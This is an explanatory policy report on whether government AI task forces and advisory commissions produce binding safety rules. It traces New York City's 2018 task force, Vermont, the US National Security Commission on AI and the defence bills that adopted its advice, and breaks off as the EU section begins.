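# Do government AI task forces and advisory commissions produce binding safety rules?

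## What advisory bodies can do and what counts as a binding safety outcome

Governments that worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often begin by appointing a task force, commission, working group or study committee. These are advisory bodies, which recommend policy but have no power to make rules. New York City's 2017 task force is the first entry in EPIC's *State Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an early survey by a privacy group. By spring 2024, MultiState's *States Studying AI*, a tracker of such efforts, had entries for 28 American states, though some describe only a hearing or two by an existing committee. Binding law on the most capable AI models is much rarer. By October 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had enacted it, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

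A group's name doesn't reliably indicate its powers. Some American commissions regulate companies, while some groups called boards or panels only give advice. Federal law defines an advisory committee by its function. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, codified as the U.S. Code chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), a task force or similar group is an advisory committee if the President or an agency uses it to obtain advice. Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, only the President or another federal officer may decide what to do with that advice.

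### Who creates them, and why

Congress usually creates its commissions by statute. *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts 174 of them from 1989 to 2025, covering many subjects and including some created to organise anniversaries. Presidents and agency heads set up far more bodies of their own. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) puts the number of federal committees at more than a thousand, with over 75,000 members.

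At the state level, a legislature, a governor or a few party leaders can create an AI task force. Illinois lawmakers created one on generative AI by statute in 2023. Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, created one by executive order in February 2024, and the same month the Republican leaders of Pennsylvania's House of Representatives appointed five of their own members to another. New York's legislature passed a bill for an AI study commission in June 2023, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it along with a batch of other proposed commissions.

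Whoever creates an advisory body usually decides who receives its report. The Congressional Research Service suggests that when a commission reports only to Congress or only to the executive, the other branch is less likely to act. A governor's task force reports to someone who can direct state agencies immediately but generally needs the legislature to bind a company.

Legislators have good reasons for wanting a study. Few of them know much about machine learning, and outside experts can spend months on a single problem. Members of both parties may reach a compromise in a commission that they could not reach in a public hearing, and a report by well-known people draws attention. Critics say legislators also use commissions to avoid blame. They get credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, and can later endorse the report if it is popular or attribute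 it to the commissioners if it is not.

Feinstein and Hemel found evidence that some federal agency committees also exist to give political appointees expert support that their own staff will not provide. They estimated the politics of more than a thousand randomly selected committee members from their campaign donations, and found that committees lean left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Agency heads also convened more policy committees where the career staff disagreed with the administration.

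There is also a serious argument for postponing AI rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which the technology changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A government that waits for an advisory body's report before passing binding rules accepts the risk of waiting. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is waiting to learn or to put off a decision, and the people involved may well want both.

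### The route from advice to an enforceable duty

Uptake means that a legislature or executive adopts all or part of a recommendation. Uptake doesn't always produce a binding rule, which is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with a penalty or an order. Guidance and company promises are not binding rules. In an American state, a recommendation has to go through roughly eight steps to become a binding rule: report, sponsor, bill, amendment, vote, signature, agency rules and enforcement.

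An advisory body can report only on what its mandate covers. Ivey's order told the Alabama task force to study generative AI in state government, so even a flawless report would have offered little on the companies that build the models. The privacy group EPIC drafted a model bill with the same focus, under which a state commission first catalogues how the state uses AI and then recommends rules for that use.

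The recommendation then needs a legislator to sponsor it by introducing a bill, and no legislator has a duty to do so. In most cases, Congress does not even have to reply to a commission. When a presidential advisory committee issues a public report, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year. The President can meet this duty by rejecting the recommendations and explaining why. The federal Act does not cover state bodies.

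An ordinary advisory body's recommendations have no effect unless someone acts on them, but Congress has reversed this default for military base closures. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, it had commissions choose which bases to close. Once the President approved a list, it took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list within a fixed period.

Advice changes considerably when it is drafted into a bill. A recommendation that "developers should be more transparent" binds no one until a drafter decides which developers it covers, what they must publish, by when, and what happens if they refuse. For example, the opening findings of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, credit an expert working group with "sound principles" (AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). State senator Scott Wiener turned those principles into clauses by amending a pending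 bill the month after the group's final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

Other legislators then amend the text. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Both chambers must still pass the same version, and a bill can die without a vote against it if a committee does not take it up before the session ends.

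A governor can veto a bill that survives the legislature, or sign it on conditions. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its own law on frontier AI, in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Under the amendments, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the original vote, according to *New York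 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A signed statute may still leave much of the work to an agency. The RAISE Act, for example, gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules. Other provisions depend on funding, and the part of SB 53 that plans a public computing cluster takes effect only if lawmakers pay for it. Statutes can also set distant deadlines. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a California law of September 2026 gives the state until January 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors. Agency staff can also resist change, as in one of the four federal cases that Feinstein and Hemel examined, where career officials at the immigration enforcement agency thwarted an advisory committee's attempt at reform.

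Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so their effect depends on how that office enforces them. SB 53 also has no force where federal law overrides it (pre-emption).

Most advice probably disappears between the report and the bill, because someone has to choose to turn it into legislation. Critics complain that decision-makers mostly ignore commissions, but the Congressional Research Service reports this as a complaint, not a measured rate. Losses during amendment and signing are harder to spot. In California and New York, the subject of the law survived both steps, but the maximum penalty for a first violation fell by 90%.

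### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A statute needs a more exact test that a company can apply to itself, and legislators in California and New York chose computing power. Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, is one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but switched to California's revenue test in the 2026 amendments.

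Fixed numbers become outdated in this field. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. Those recommendations go to the legislature, where they will need a sponsor. Singer and colleagues still list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing the law.

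### Five outcome levels

"Binding" outcomes range from a fine for a careless employer to a ban on releasing a dangerous model. The scale below sorts outcomes by whom they bind. The scale is original to this report, and the examples are invented.

| Level | Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No action | A commission on AI in hospitals delivers its report, and no bill or order follows. |
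| 1 | Guidance or voluntary commitments | A ministry publishes a checklist for testing chatbots, and six companies promise to use it. |
| 2 | Duties on government | A statute makes every state agency publish a yearly list of its AI systems. |
| 3 | Enforceable duties on companies that make or use AI | Employers must tell job applicants when AI screens them, or pay a fine. |
| 4 | Enforceable safety duties on frontier developers | A developer must test each new frontier model for help with biological weapons, and a regulator can block the release of an untested one. |

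When one report leads to several outcomes, the highest level counts. A document's level can also change over time. A safety plan that a frontier developer publishes voluntarily is at level 1, but it moves to level 4 once the state can fine the developer for not publishing or not following it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53, a level 4 law, as an attempt to make such voluntary plans enforceable. The legislature's stated reason was that the major developers already published these plans, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

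A high-level rule can still be lenient. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large frontier developer. A level 3 law with heavy fines could easily cost a company more.

### How counting misleads

The obvious way to judge an advisory body is by the share of its recommendations that became law. Suppose a commission makes 20 recommendations, and two years later the legislature passes a statute containing 8 of them. Five of the 8 put duties on state agencies, such as training staff and listing the AI systems in use. The other 3 bind companies, and 1 of those binds frontier developers.

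The commission's chair can truthfully report a success rate of 40% (8 of 20). A consumer group interested in what companies must do would get 15% (3 of 20), and someone worried about the most capable models would get 5% (1 of 20). All three figures are correct, but they count different outcomes, and readers can't tell from a percentage alone which outcome was counted.

The denominator is just as unreliable, because it depends on how the commission divides up its proposals. If the commission had combined its 12 unsuccessful recommendations into 4 longer ones, the same statute would have given it a rate of 8 out of 12, or 67%. The rate also counts every recommendation equally, whether it proposes holding an annual conference or licensing frontier models.

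Partial adoption makes this problem worse. Suppose the single recommendation on frontier developers called for yearly outside audits, but the statute only requires developers to describe how they use outside auditors. The 5% could then be recorded as 5% or zero, depending on whether partial adoption counts. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that SB 53 at one stage required annual third-party audits from 2030, in response to the working group's advice on outside assessment. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties. A fair record would note that the law took up some of the advice but dropped the audit requirement.

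Some laws would have passed without a commission's advice. If 6 of the 8 provisions in the invented statute were already in a pending bill when the commission first met, at most 2 of its 20 recommendations, or 10%, can be credited with producing law. Real cases are seldom this clear. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and passed the Senate in May, before the working group published its final report in June, yet the bill's sponsor rewrote it afterwards. Praise for the report in the law's findings shows only that legislators wanted to cite it. Comparing the bill's text before and after the report is a better test, though it cannot rule out that the sponsor would have made the same changes anyway.

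## The first task forces: New York City and Vermont

New York City's task force began as a bill that would have required city agencies to post online the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced the bill in August 2017. He had found that he couldn't answer constituents who asked about the outcomes these systems produced. The civil liberties group NYCLU, which supported the bill, noted that agencies would also have to let members of the public submit test data and see the results.

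At a hearing that October, city officials said the bill was hard to implement, created security risks and might let people "game" the systems. Tech:NYC, an industry group, called the bill "unworkable" because it could expose confidential information, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017). The objections had some merit, since people who know how a fraud-detection system works can learn to evade it.

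One milder draft from that autumn dropped the source code requirement. It would instead have required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system in city agencies, with its purpose, and either publish a plan for releasing technical information or explain why the city could not. It also created a task force. In December, after negotiations, the committee removed all the disclosure duties and kept only the task force. The Council passed the bill 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

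*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) is the fullest account of these negotiations. It is a "shadow report" by advocates and researchers, many of whom had wanted the stronger bill. The New York City Council's official bill history, *Automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), confirms the December amendment.

Local Law 49 gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects, including how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could detect discriminatory effects. The law expressly left the city free to ignore the advice. It also gave the members no power to demand information from agencies.

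### The dispute over the list

De Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. It had 20 volunteer members, with officials from three city offices as its chairs and a mix of academics, advocates and agency staff. They spent much of the first year arguing over what counted as an automated decision system. The task force's report later explained that the law's definition, read literally, could include someone adding up a column in a spreadsheet (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

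Members from outside government repeatedly asked to see the systems the city used. In April 2019 the lead chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told a Council hearing that the city did not plan to list them for the task force or the public. The chairs admitted that members had not yet reviewed a single system almost a year after being appointed. One outside member testified that the task force could not fulfil its mandate without this information. A week later, the AI Now Institute, a research group with a member on the task force, published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

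According to the task force's report, some members thought they had to study real examples, while others worried about privacy, security and trade secrets, or doubted that anyone could say which tools met the definition. They eventually agreed on a legal review procedure and examined four systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

A later city inventory shows some of what they missed. New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists a model at the city's child welfare agency that predicts which children are most likely to suffer severe harm. The agency uses it to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for extra review. It first used the model in May 2018, the month de Blasio appointed the task force. The agency had a seat on the task force, but none of the four examples came from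 it.

The law called for criteria to decide which systems to oversee. Members who had seen only four systems could list relevant factors, such as the use of personal data or the size of the possible harm, but they had little chance to test whether those factors would identify the systems that needed oversight.

### The report and the algorithms officer

The task force published its report in November 2019. It had reduced more than 400 suggestions to 27 recommendations under eight headings. The main one was for a central body to guide agencies and set citywide policy. Some members wanted this body to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report did not recommend them.

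The report acknowledged that the task force sometimes reached consensus by choosing a more general recommendation over a specific one. For example, Local Law 49 had called for recommendations on a procedure for detecting discriminatory effects, and the task force recommended that the new central body develop one. Much of the original assignment therefore passed to an office that did not yet exist. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that one member publicly criticised the outcome and the city defended itself.

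De Blasio created a version of that office the same day. New York City Office of the Mayor's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019) established an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, "informed by" the task force's recommendations. The officer had ten duties, including writing policies on fair use, designing a system for agencies to report their tools and setting up a way to investigate complaints. The order directed agencies to cooperate, but Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) pointed out that the officer had no guarantee of getting a full list of systems and that the city had not allotted a budget for the post.

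The order was in force for 25 months. In that time the city created a reporting framework, but no policies on fair use and no mechanism for complaints, according to an audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported in City & State (2023). The next mayor, Eric Adams, abolished the post in January 2022 through *Executive Order 3* (New York City Office of the Mayor, 2022). Its responsibilities went to a new Office of Technology and Innovation.

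### Which later city laws came from the report

The clearest candidate for a binding rule that grew out of the task force is New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022), which requires every agency to report the algorithmic tools it used in the past year. For each tool, the agency must give the purpose, the data and any vendor involved. The task force had recommended that agencies report such information and that the city publish it where legally possible. Council member Peter Koo introduced the bill a week after the task force's report. The Council considered it in January 2020 at a hearing that also reviewed the task force law, according to links in a statement by the civic technology group BetaNYC (2021).

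The new law's definition covers only tools that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or interests, and it excludes spreadsheets and calculators used for basic tasks. This deals with the problem that had occupied the task force for months, which suggests that the Council had learned from that experience.

The autumn 2017 draft already required a public list of systems and their purposes, so the task force can be credited only with reviving and refining that requirement. Local Law 35 took effect in January 2022, 48 months after the law that created the task force and 44 months after the mayor appointed its members. Had the Council passed the earlier draft, the city would have had to publish a list about four years sooner. That list might have been unmanageable under the old definition, but legislators could have narrowed the definition and kept the list.

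Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022 and 86 for 2025. In the latest round, 39 of the 58 participating agencies reported none. Local Law 35 contains no penalty for incomplete reporting, and the comptroller found in August 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

A second set of laws is less closely connected to the report. In November 2025 the Council passed three bills, together called the GUARD Act, to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted this as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own use of algorithmic tools. The new office must assess tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints from the public and order corrective action. It must also set basic standards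 for agencies and publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council (2025).

These duties closely resemble the task force's recommendations, and some of the wording seems to have come through de Blasio's order, which called for a "public-facing platform that provides a mechanism" for receiving the public's comments and questions. The same phrase appears in the bill summary on intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The task force was at most one of several influences, since six years separate its report from the vote and the comptroller had criticised the same gaps in a 2023 audit.

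The city's 2021 law on audits of automated hiring tools did not come from the task force. It applies to employers, and the task force said in its report that private-sector use was outside its scope. The hiring bill, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, also had a different lead sponsor, Laurie Cumbo. Three of its sponsors had backed the task force law, which suggests a shared interest in the subject but does not connect the bill to any of the task force's 27 recommendations. Counting the hiring law as a result of the task force would raise its outcome from level 2 (duties on government) to level 3 (duties on companies) based on a subject the task force did not study.

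The table matches the eight groups of recommendations with their results as of August 2026.

| Recommendation in 2019 | Result |
|---|---|
| Create a central body to guide agencies | An officer from 2019 to 2022, then a technology office; the 2025 laws require a dedicated office |
| Set priorities among systems | Local Law 35 covers tools with a material effect on the public |
| Give agencies staff, money and best practices | Preliminary guidance on generative AI, but no consistent citywide standards |
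| Educate the public | A yearly report describes each tool, with an open data set |
| Involve the public | Activities include four sessions in Queens libraries in 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each |
| Report and publish information on systems | Required by Local Law 35, but the inventory is incomplete |
| Handle questions and challenges from individuals | No formal process for public concerns; the new office must create one |
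| Assess systems for discriminatory effects | Some risk assessments, partly voluntary; the new office must assess tools before use |

New York City therefore reached level 2. The only recommendation with a clear statutory result before 2025 was the one on reporting.

### Vermont and the other state bodies

Four states set up AI bodies in 2018 and 2019, three of them with much wider mandates than New York City's. New York State's commission, which Governor Andrew Cuomo approved in July 2019, had until the end of 2020 to report on data privacy, possible regulation and its effect on the technology industry, according to *How State Politics Is Playing a Huge Role in Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019). Alabama's commission could study "all aspects" of AI, as EPIC noted. Washington, which later created another AI task force, limited its first body to the effects of AI on employment. Brandie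 Nonnecke, a policy researcher at the University of California, told Vanian that such groups would help legislators write better bills. Their mandates don't show whether they did, so mandates alone are not enough to assign any of these three bodies an outcome level.

Vermont did pass legislation after its task force reported. The legislature created the task force in 2018 to examine the responsible growth of the state's technology markets, the government's use of AI and appropriate regulation of the field. The task force issued an update in February 2019 and its final report in January 2020. In 2022 the legislature passed an act that created an AI division in state government, an advisory council and an inventory of the state's systems.

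These provisions mainly concern the government's own use of AI, one of the three subjects in the original mandate. Vermont's outcome is therefore also level 2, and its time to law was about four years, close to New York City's. The act came two years after the final report, which makes it harder to attribute the law to the task force.

### Why a permanent successor mattered

Local Law 49 required New York City's task force to dissolve 60 days after submitting its report. The report had left most of the detailed work to a future body, so its value depended heavily on whether that body survived. De Blasio created the officer's post by executive order, and Adams needed only another executive order to end it. Vermont created its AI division by statute, which a new governor cannot repeal alone.

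New York City law now provides for an office too. The deadline for creating it was June 2026. City Hall said that summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing further by late August.

A permanent body could also ease the access problem that hampered the task force. Eighteen months is little time to negotiate with lawyers and agencies over each system, whereas a standing office can collect information every year and follow up on what is missing. But someone still has to check what agencies submit. New York City has required yearly reports since 2022, but the comptroller found that the city relied on agencies to identify their own tools.

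## The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress began turning the advice of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) into law before the commission had finished its final report. The NSCAI worked from 2019 to 2021 on how the United States should use AI for defence and stay ahead of China. The commission counted 19 of its recommendations in a statute enacted in January 2021, less than 29 months after Congress created the commission. New York City's task force took 48 months to get one reporting requirement. The federal commission had much better access to legislators, and most of its recommendations were less contentious.

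### Mandate and members

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for a national security commission on AI in March 2018. Congress created the commission in that year's defence act, which President Trump signed on August 13, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported at the time. The act required the commissioners to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence. The preface to the commission's *Final Report* lists their subjects, including competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, data sharing, ethics and the risks of military use. No item specifically covered the dangers of commercial AI to the public.

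Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to Wired's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. Other members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. A third of the members therefore had current or recent ties to four companies that compete for Pentagon contracts.

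Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Wired that the commission was an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Yll Bajraktari, its executive director, pointed out that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry and that lawmakers and agencies had appointed them. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained from the final vote on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. EPIC sued for the commission's records and won, but the ethics forms it received had the details blacked out.

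### Advice in instalments

NSCAI agreed with the House and Senate armed services committees to issue recommendations throughout 2020, instead of publishing one large report at the end as many commissions do. According to *Joint Written Testimony* to the House (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2020), AI was moving too fast for the traditional approach: "We could not retreat for a year before delivering a final report."

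The commission sent an initial report in July 2019 and an interim report that November. By September 2020 it had made more than 80 recommendations. It sent a second interim report that October and its 756-page final report in March 2021.

This schedule suited the congressional calendar. The first quarterly memo came out in March 2020, early enough for the House to put 11 provisions based on it into that year's defence bill. If the commissioners had saved everything for March 2021, they would have missed that bill.

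The commission also kept working after its final report. Bajraktari said it would spend the next six months on implementation, especially on getting proposals into the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The commission closed on October 1, 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced a private successor headed by Bajraktari. Schmidt was funding it with his own money, Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*.

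### How a recommendation got into the defence bill

One of the 19 recommendations concerned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI. Its director reported to the Defense Department's chief information officer. The commissioners wanted the director to report to the Secretary of Defense or, if the Secretary preferred, to the Deputy Secretary, so that AI projects would have a powerful sponsor.

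The Secretary could have made this change without a new law but had not done so by September 2020, so the House wrote it into its version of the defence bill. The Senate still had to agree. At a hearing that month, Representative Chrissy Houlahan asked the commissioners to explain why senators should accept the change, and Work answered that it should happen as soon as possible. The exchange is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). The final act required the director to report to the Deputy Secretary.

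NSCAI's final report came with proposed bills and executive orders, and its *Appendices and Blueprints* include an appendix of draft legislative language. A legislator who liked an idea could copy the text instead of having it drafted, which removed one of the steps at which advice is usually dropped.

The recommendations also had the support of Stefanik, who had introduced the commission's founding bill and was the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that dealt with military technology, and James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired it. Together they sponsored the 11 amendments of 2020. The following year they secured nearly a dozen more in the House committee's bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. NSCAI's *Staff List* names two legislative affairs staff, and the commission dealt with at least a dozen committees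 besides the six that oversaw it.

The third advantage was the defence bill itself. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and the act for fiscal year 2022 (FY2022) was the 61st in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*. Trump vetoed the FY2021 act, but Congress overrode the veto and the act became law on January 1, 2021 (Kamarck and Kapp, *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*). A separate bill on the reporting line of one Pentagon office would hardly have attracted the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

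Another commission's record suggests that this route mattered more than the subject. In the same 2018 act, Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to study cyber defence. The commission reports that 25 of its recommendations entered the FY2021 act (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021). Two sitting members of Congress led it and Langevin was a commissioner, whereas NSCAI had no sitting legislators. Two cases can't show how much of the commissions' success was due to the bill and how much to the people. In a memo of lessons for such commissions, the think tank FDD (2025) recommends draft legislation, staff with Capitol Hill experience and a relatively short report, although NSCAI succeeded without a short report.

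Despite its good access, the commission did not get everything it recommended. Schmidt told the September 2020 hearing that a Digital Service Academy, a civilian college to train technologists for government, was "perhaps our strongest recommendation", and that there was "infinite appetite for this idea, if we can find the money". The defence act still did not include the academy in December 2021, according to CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a set of comments by staff at a Washington think tank. The staff also wanted more for recruitment and research infrastructure than Congress had provided.

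### Nineteen recommendations, not 190 laws

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, wrongly said that "over 190 laws" that year included the commission's advice, and credited the figure to Wired. Wired's article gives the commission's own count of 19 recommendations in the FY2021 defence act. The newsletter item later gives the same number, attributing it to the commission's former spokesperson.

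The numbering of federal laws rules out the larger figure. Each Congress numbers its public laws in order. The FY2022 defence act, passed in December 2021, was number 81 for the Congress that had convened that January, so that Congress had passed fewer than 190 laws on all subjects by then. The mistake probably began with the commission's closing statement, which ExecutiveGov reported as saying that the FY2021 act contained "over 19" recommendations. Someone may have added a zero and then confused recommendations with laws.

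The figure of 19 is the commission's own count, and it is about 24% of the roughly 80 recommendations published by September 2020. The October interim report added 66 actions, according to ASME's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases 2020 Interim Report*, though MeriTalk put the number that the commissioners approved at 71. If 66 is correct and none repeated earlier advice, the share falls to 13%. Neither percentage is a fair success rate, because many of the recommendations were for the President or an agency and didn't need a statute.

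There is no similar count for the FY2022 act, though CNAS's staff said "several" recommendations made it in. U.S. Congress' *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* also required the Secretary of Defense to report every year for two years on each NSCAI recommendation to the department. The Secretary had to give a timetable for the recommendations the department would carry out and a justification for any it rejected. The duty to respond was therefore binding, but the department did not have to adopt the recommendations.

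The table sorts six adopted recommendations by outcome level. They are examples that Wired, The Batch and CNAS mention, not a random sample.

| Recommendation | Defence act | Who must act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report to the Deputy Secretary | FY2021 | Department of Defense | 2 |
| Use an exchange programme to bring in AI staff from technology companies | FY2021 | Department of Defense | 2 |
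| Test recruits for computational thinking | FY2021 | Armed services | 2 |
| Train personnel offices to find and develop AI talent | FY2021 | Government personnel offices | 2 |
| Fund AI research outside defence | FY2021 | Federal research funders | 2 |
| Create a Digital Talent Recruiting Officer | FY2022 | Department of Defense | 2 |

All six impose duties on government. The remaining recommendations could include a duty on companies, but this seems unlikely. When the commissioners told the House in 2020 which provisions they most wanted to keep, they listed research funding, Pentagon organisation, chip manufacturing, responsible use and the federal workforce. For technology companies, the adopted advice mostly meant closer ties with the government as a large customer.

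### Testing and reliability

The commissioners took safety seriously, but mainly as a condition for using AI. If systems often fail or behave unpredictably, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", according to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the final report. The commissioners recommended research on making systems robust, more AI testing capacity at the Department of Defense and a senior official for responsible AI in each main agency. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) also noted a proposal for third-party centres to test national security AI that affects people in the United States.

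The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. To protect civil liberties, it called for risk assessments and an independent auditor for federal AI systems. It also proposed a task force to recommend legal restrictions on AI. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) welcomed the safeguards but objected that the commissioners had proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact.

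Some of the commission's advice would have bound private parties. In *Joint Written Testimony* on the final report, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked for export controls on chipmaking equipment and more disclosure by investors from rival countries, to keep technology away from competitors. Their summary does not propose requiring companies to test models before selling them to the public.

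The commission's safety advice was for the government's own systems, and none of the adopted recommendations in the table put a safety duty on anyone outside government. The commission closed about a year before ChatGPT's release, so faulting it much for ignoring frontier models would be unfair.

### The FY2026 defence act

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the defence bill, and that Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. The FY2026 bill became law on December 18, 2025, more than four years after NSCAI closed, so any resemblance between its provisions and the commission's advice is weak evidence of influence.

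The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, or until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, model theft, and instructions hidden in the material models process. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report to Congress on the department's current practices was due by August 31, 2026. Another section requires a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including their performance and compliance with the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

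These are level 2 duties. Section 1513 goes a little further because it orders the department to write AI security standards that will become requirements in its procurement contracts. A frontier developer would have to meet them to sell to the Pentagon, but one that refused could still sell the same model to everyone else, so this falls short of a general safety duty.

The act also shows that a defence bill can bind private parties directly. According to Kraus, it restricts American investment in AI, chips and supercomputing linked to China and other countries of concern. So the use of a defence bill alone can't explain why NSCAI's adopted advice stayed at level 2. The commission's mandate and its members' view of what was urgent must be part of the reason.

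Even a duty on government depends on the officials who carry it out. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Kraus quotes, treats moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", and it set up a board to remove barriers to faster adoption. Kraus thinks the assessment framework might be less focused on safety than the statute's wording suggests.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) also required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must write a policy for how the department will evaluate, adopt and control AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including artificial general intelligence. The statute does not define this term, which usually means AI that could do most of the mental work people do. The committee must also forecast how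 frontier models will develop, study what rival countries might do with them, and consider how commanders could override them.

In 2020, Work had proposed a similar steering group with four members: the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the department's head of research and the deputy head of national intelligence. The first two now co-chair the new committee and the third is a member. The intelligence official is not on the committee, and the House's 2020 version had no representative from any intelligence agency, although the commissioners had called the link with those agencies a central goal.

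The new committee differs from NSCAI in its membership. The statute names 13 senior defence officials and lets the Secretary add others from the department and its innovation centres. These officials can put some of their conclusions into practice, which Schmidt and his colleagues could not. But the statute gives no seats to civil liberties groups or members of Congress, and the committee's remit is the military's use of AI. It has no power over what a frontier developer releases to the public.

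The Deputy Secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. If Congress keeps to its usual calendar, that is just in time for legislators to use them in the FY2028 defence bill. The committee's legal authority lasts until the end of 2027, so its members could spend most of a year promoting their proposals, as NSCAI did for six months. NSCAI also published its work in instalments. The new committee may do the same, but the statute does not require it to do so or to draft legislation.

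## The European Union's expert group and the AI Act

The NSCAI's adopted advice bound parts of the American government, while expert advice in the European Union (EU) contributed to a law that binds companies. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Six years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which turned several of the group's ideas into legal duties. Most of the rules that grew out of the group's work do not apply yet, but the Act's rules for the most capable models, which have a different origin, already do.

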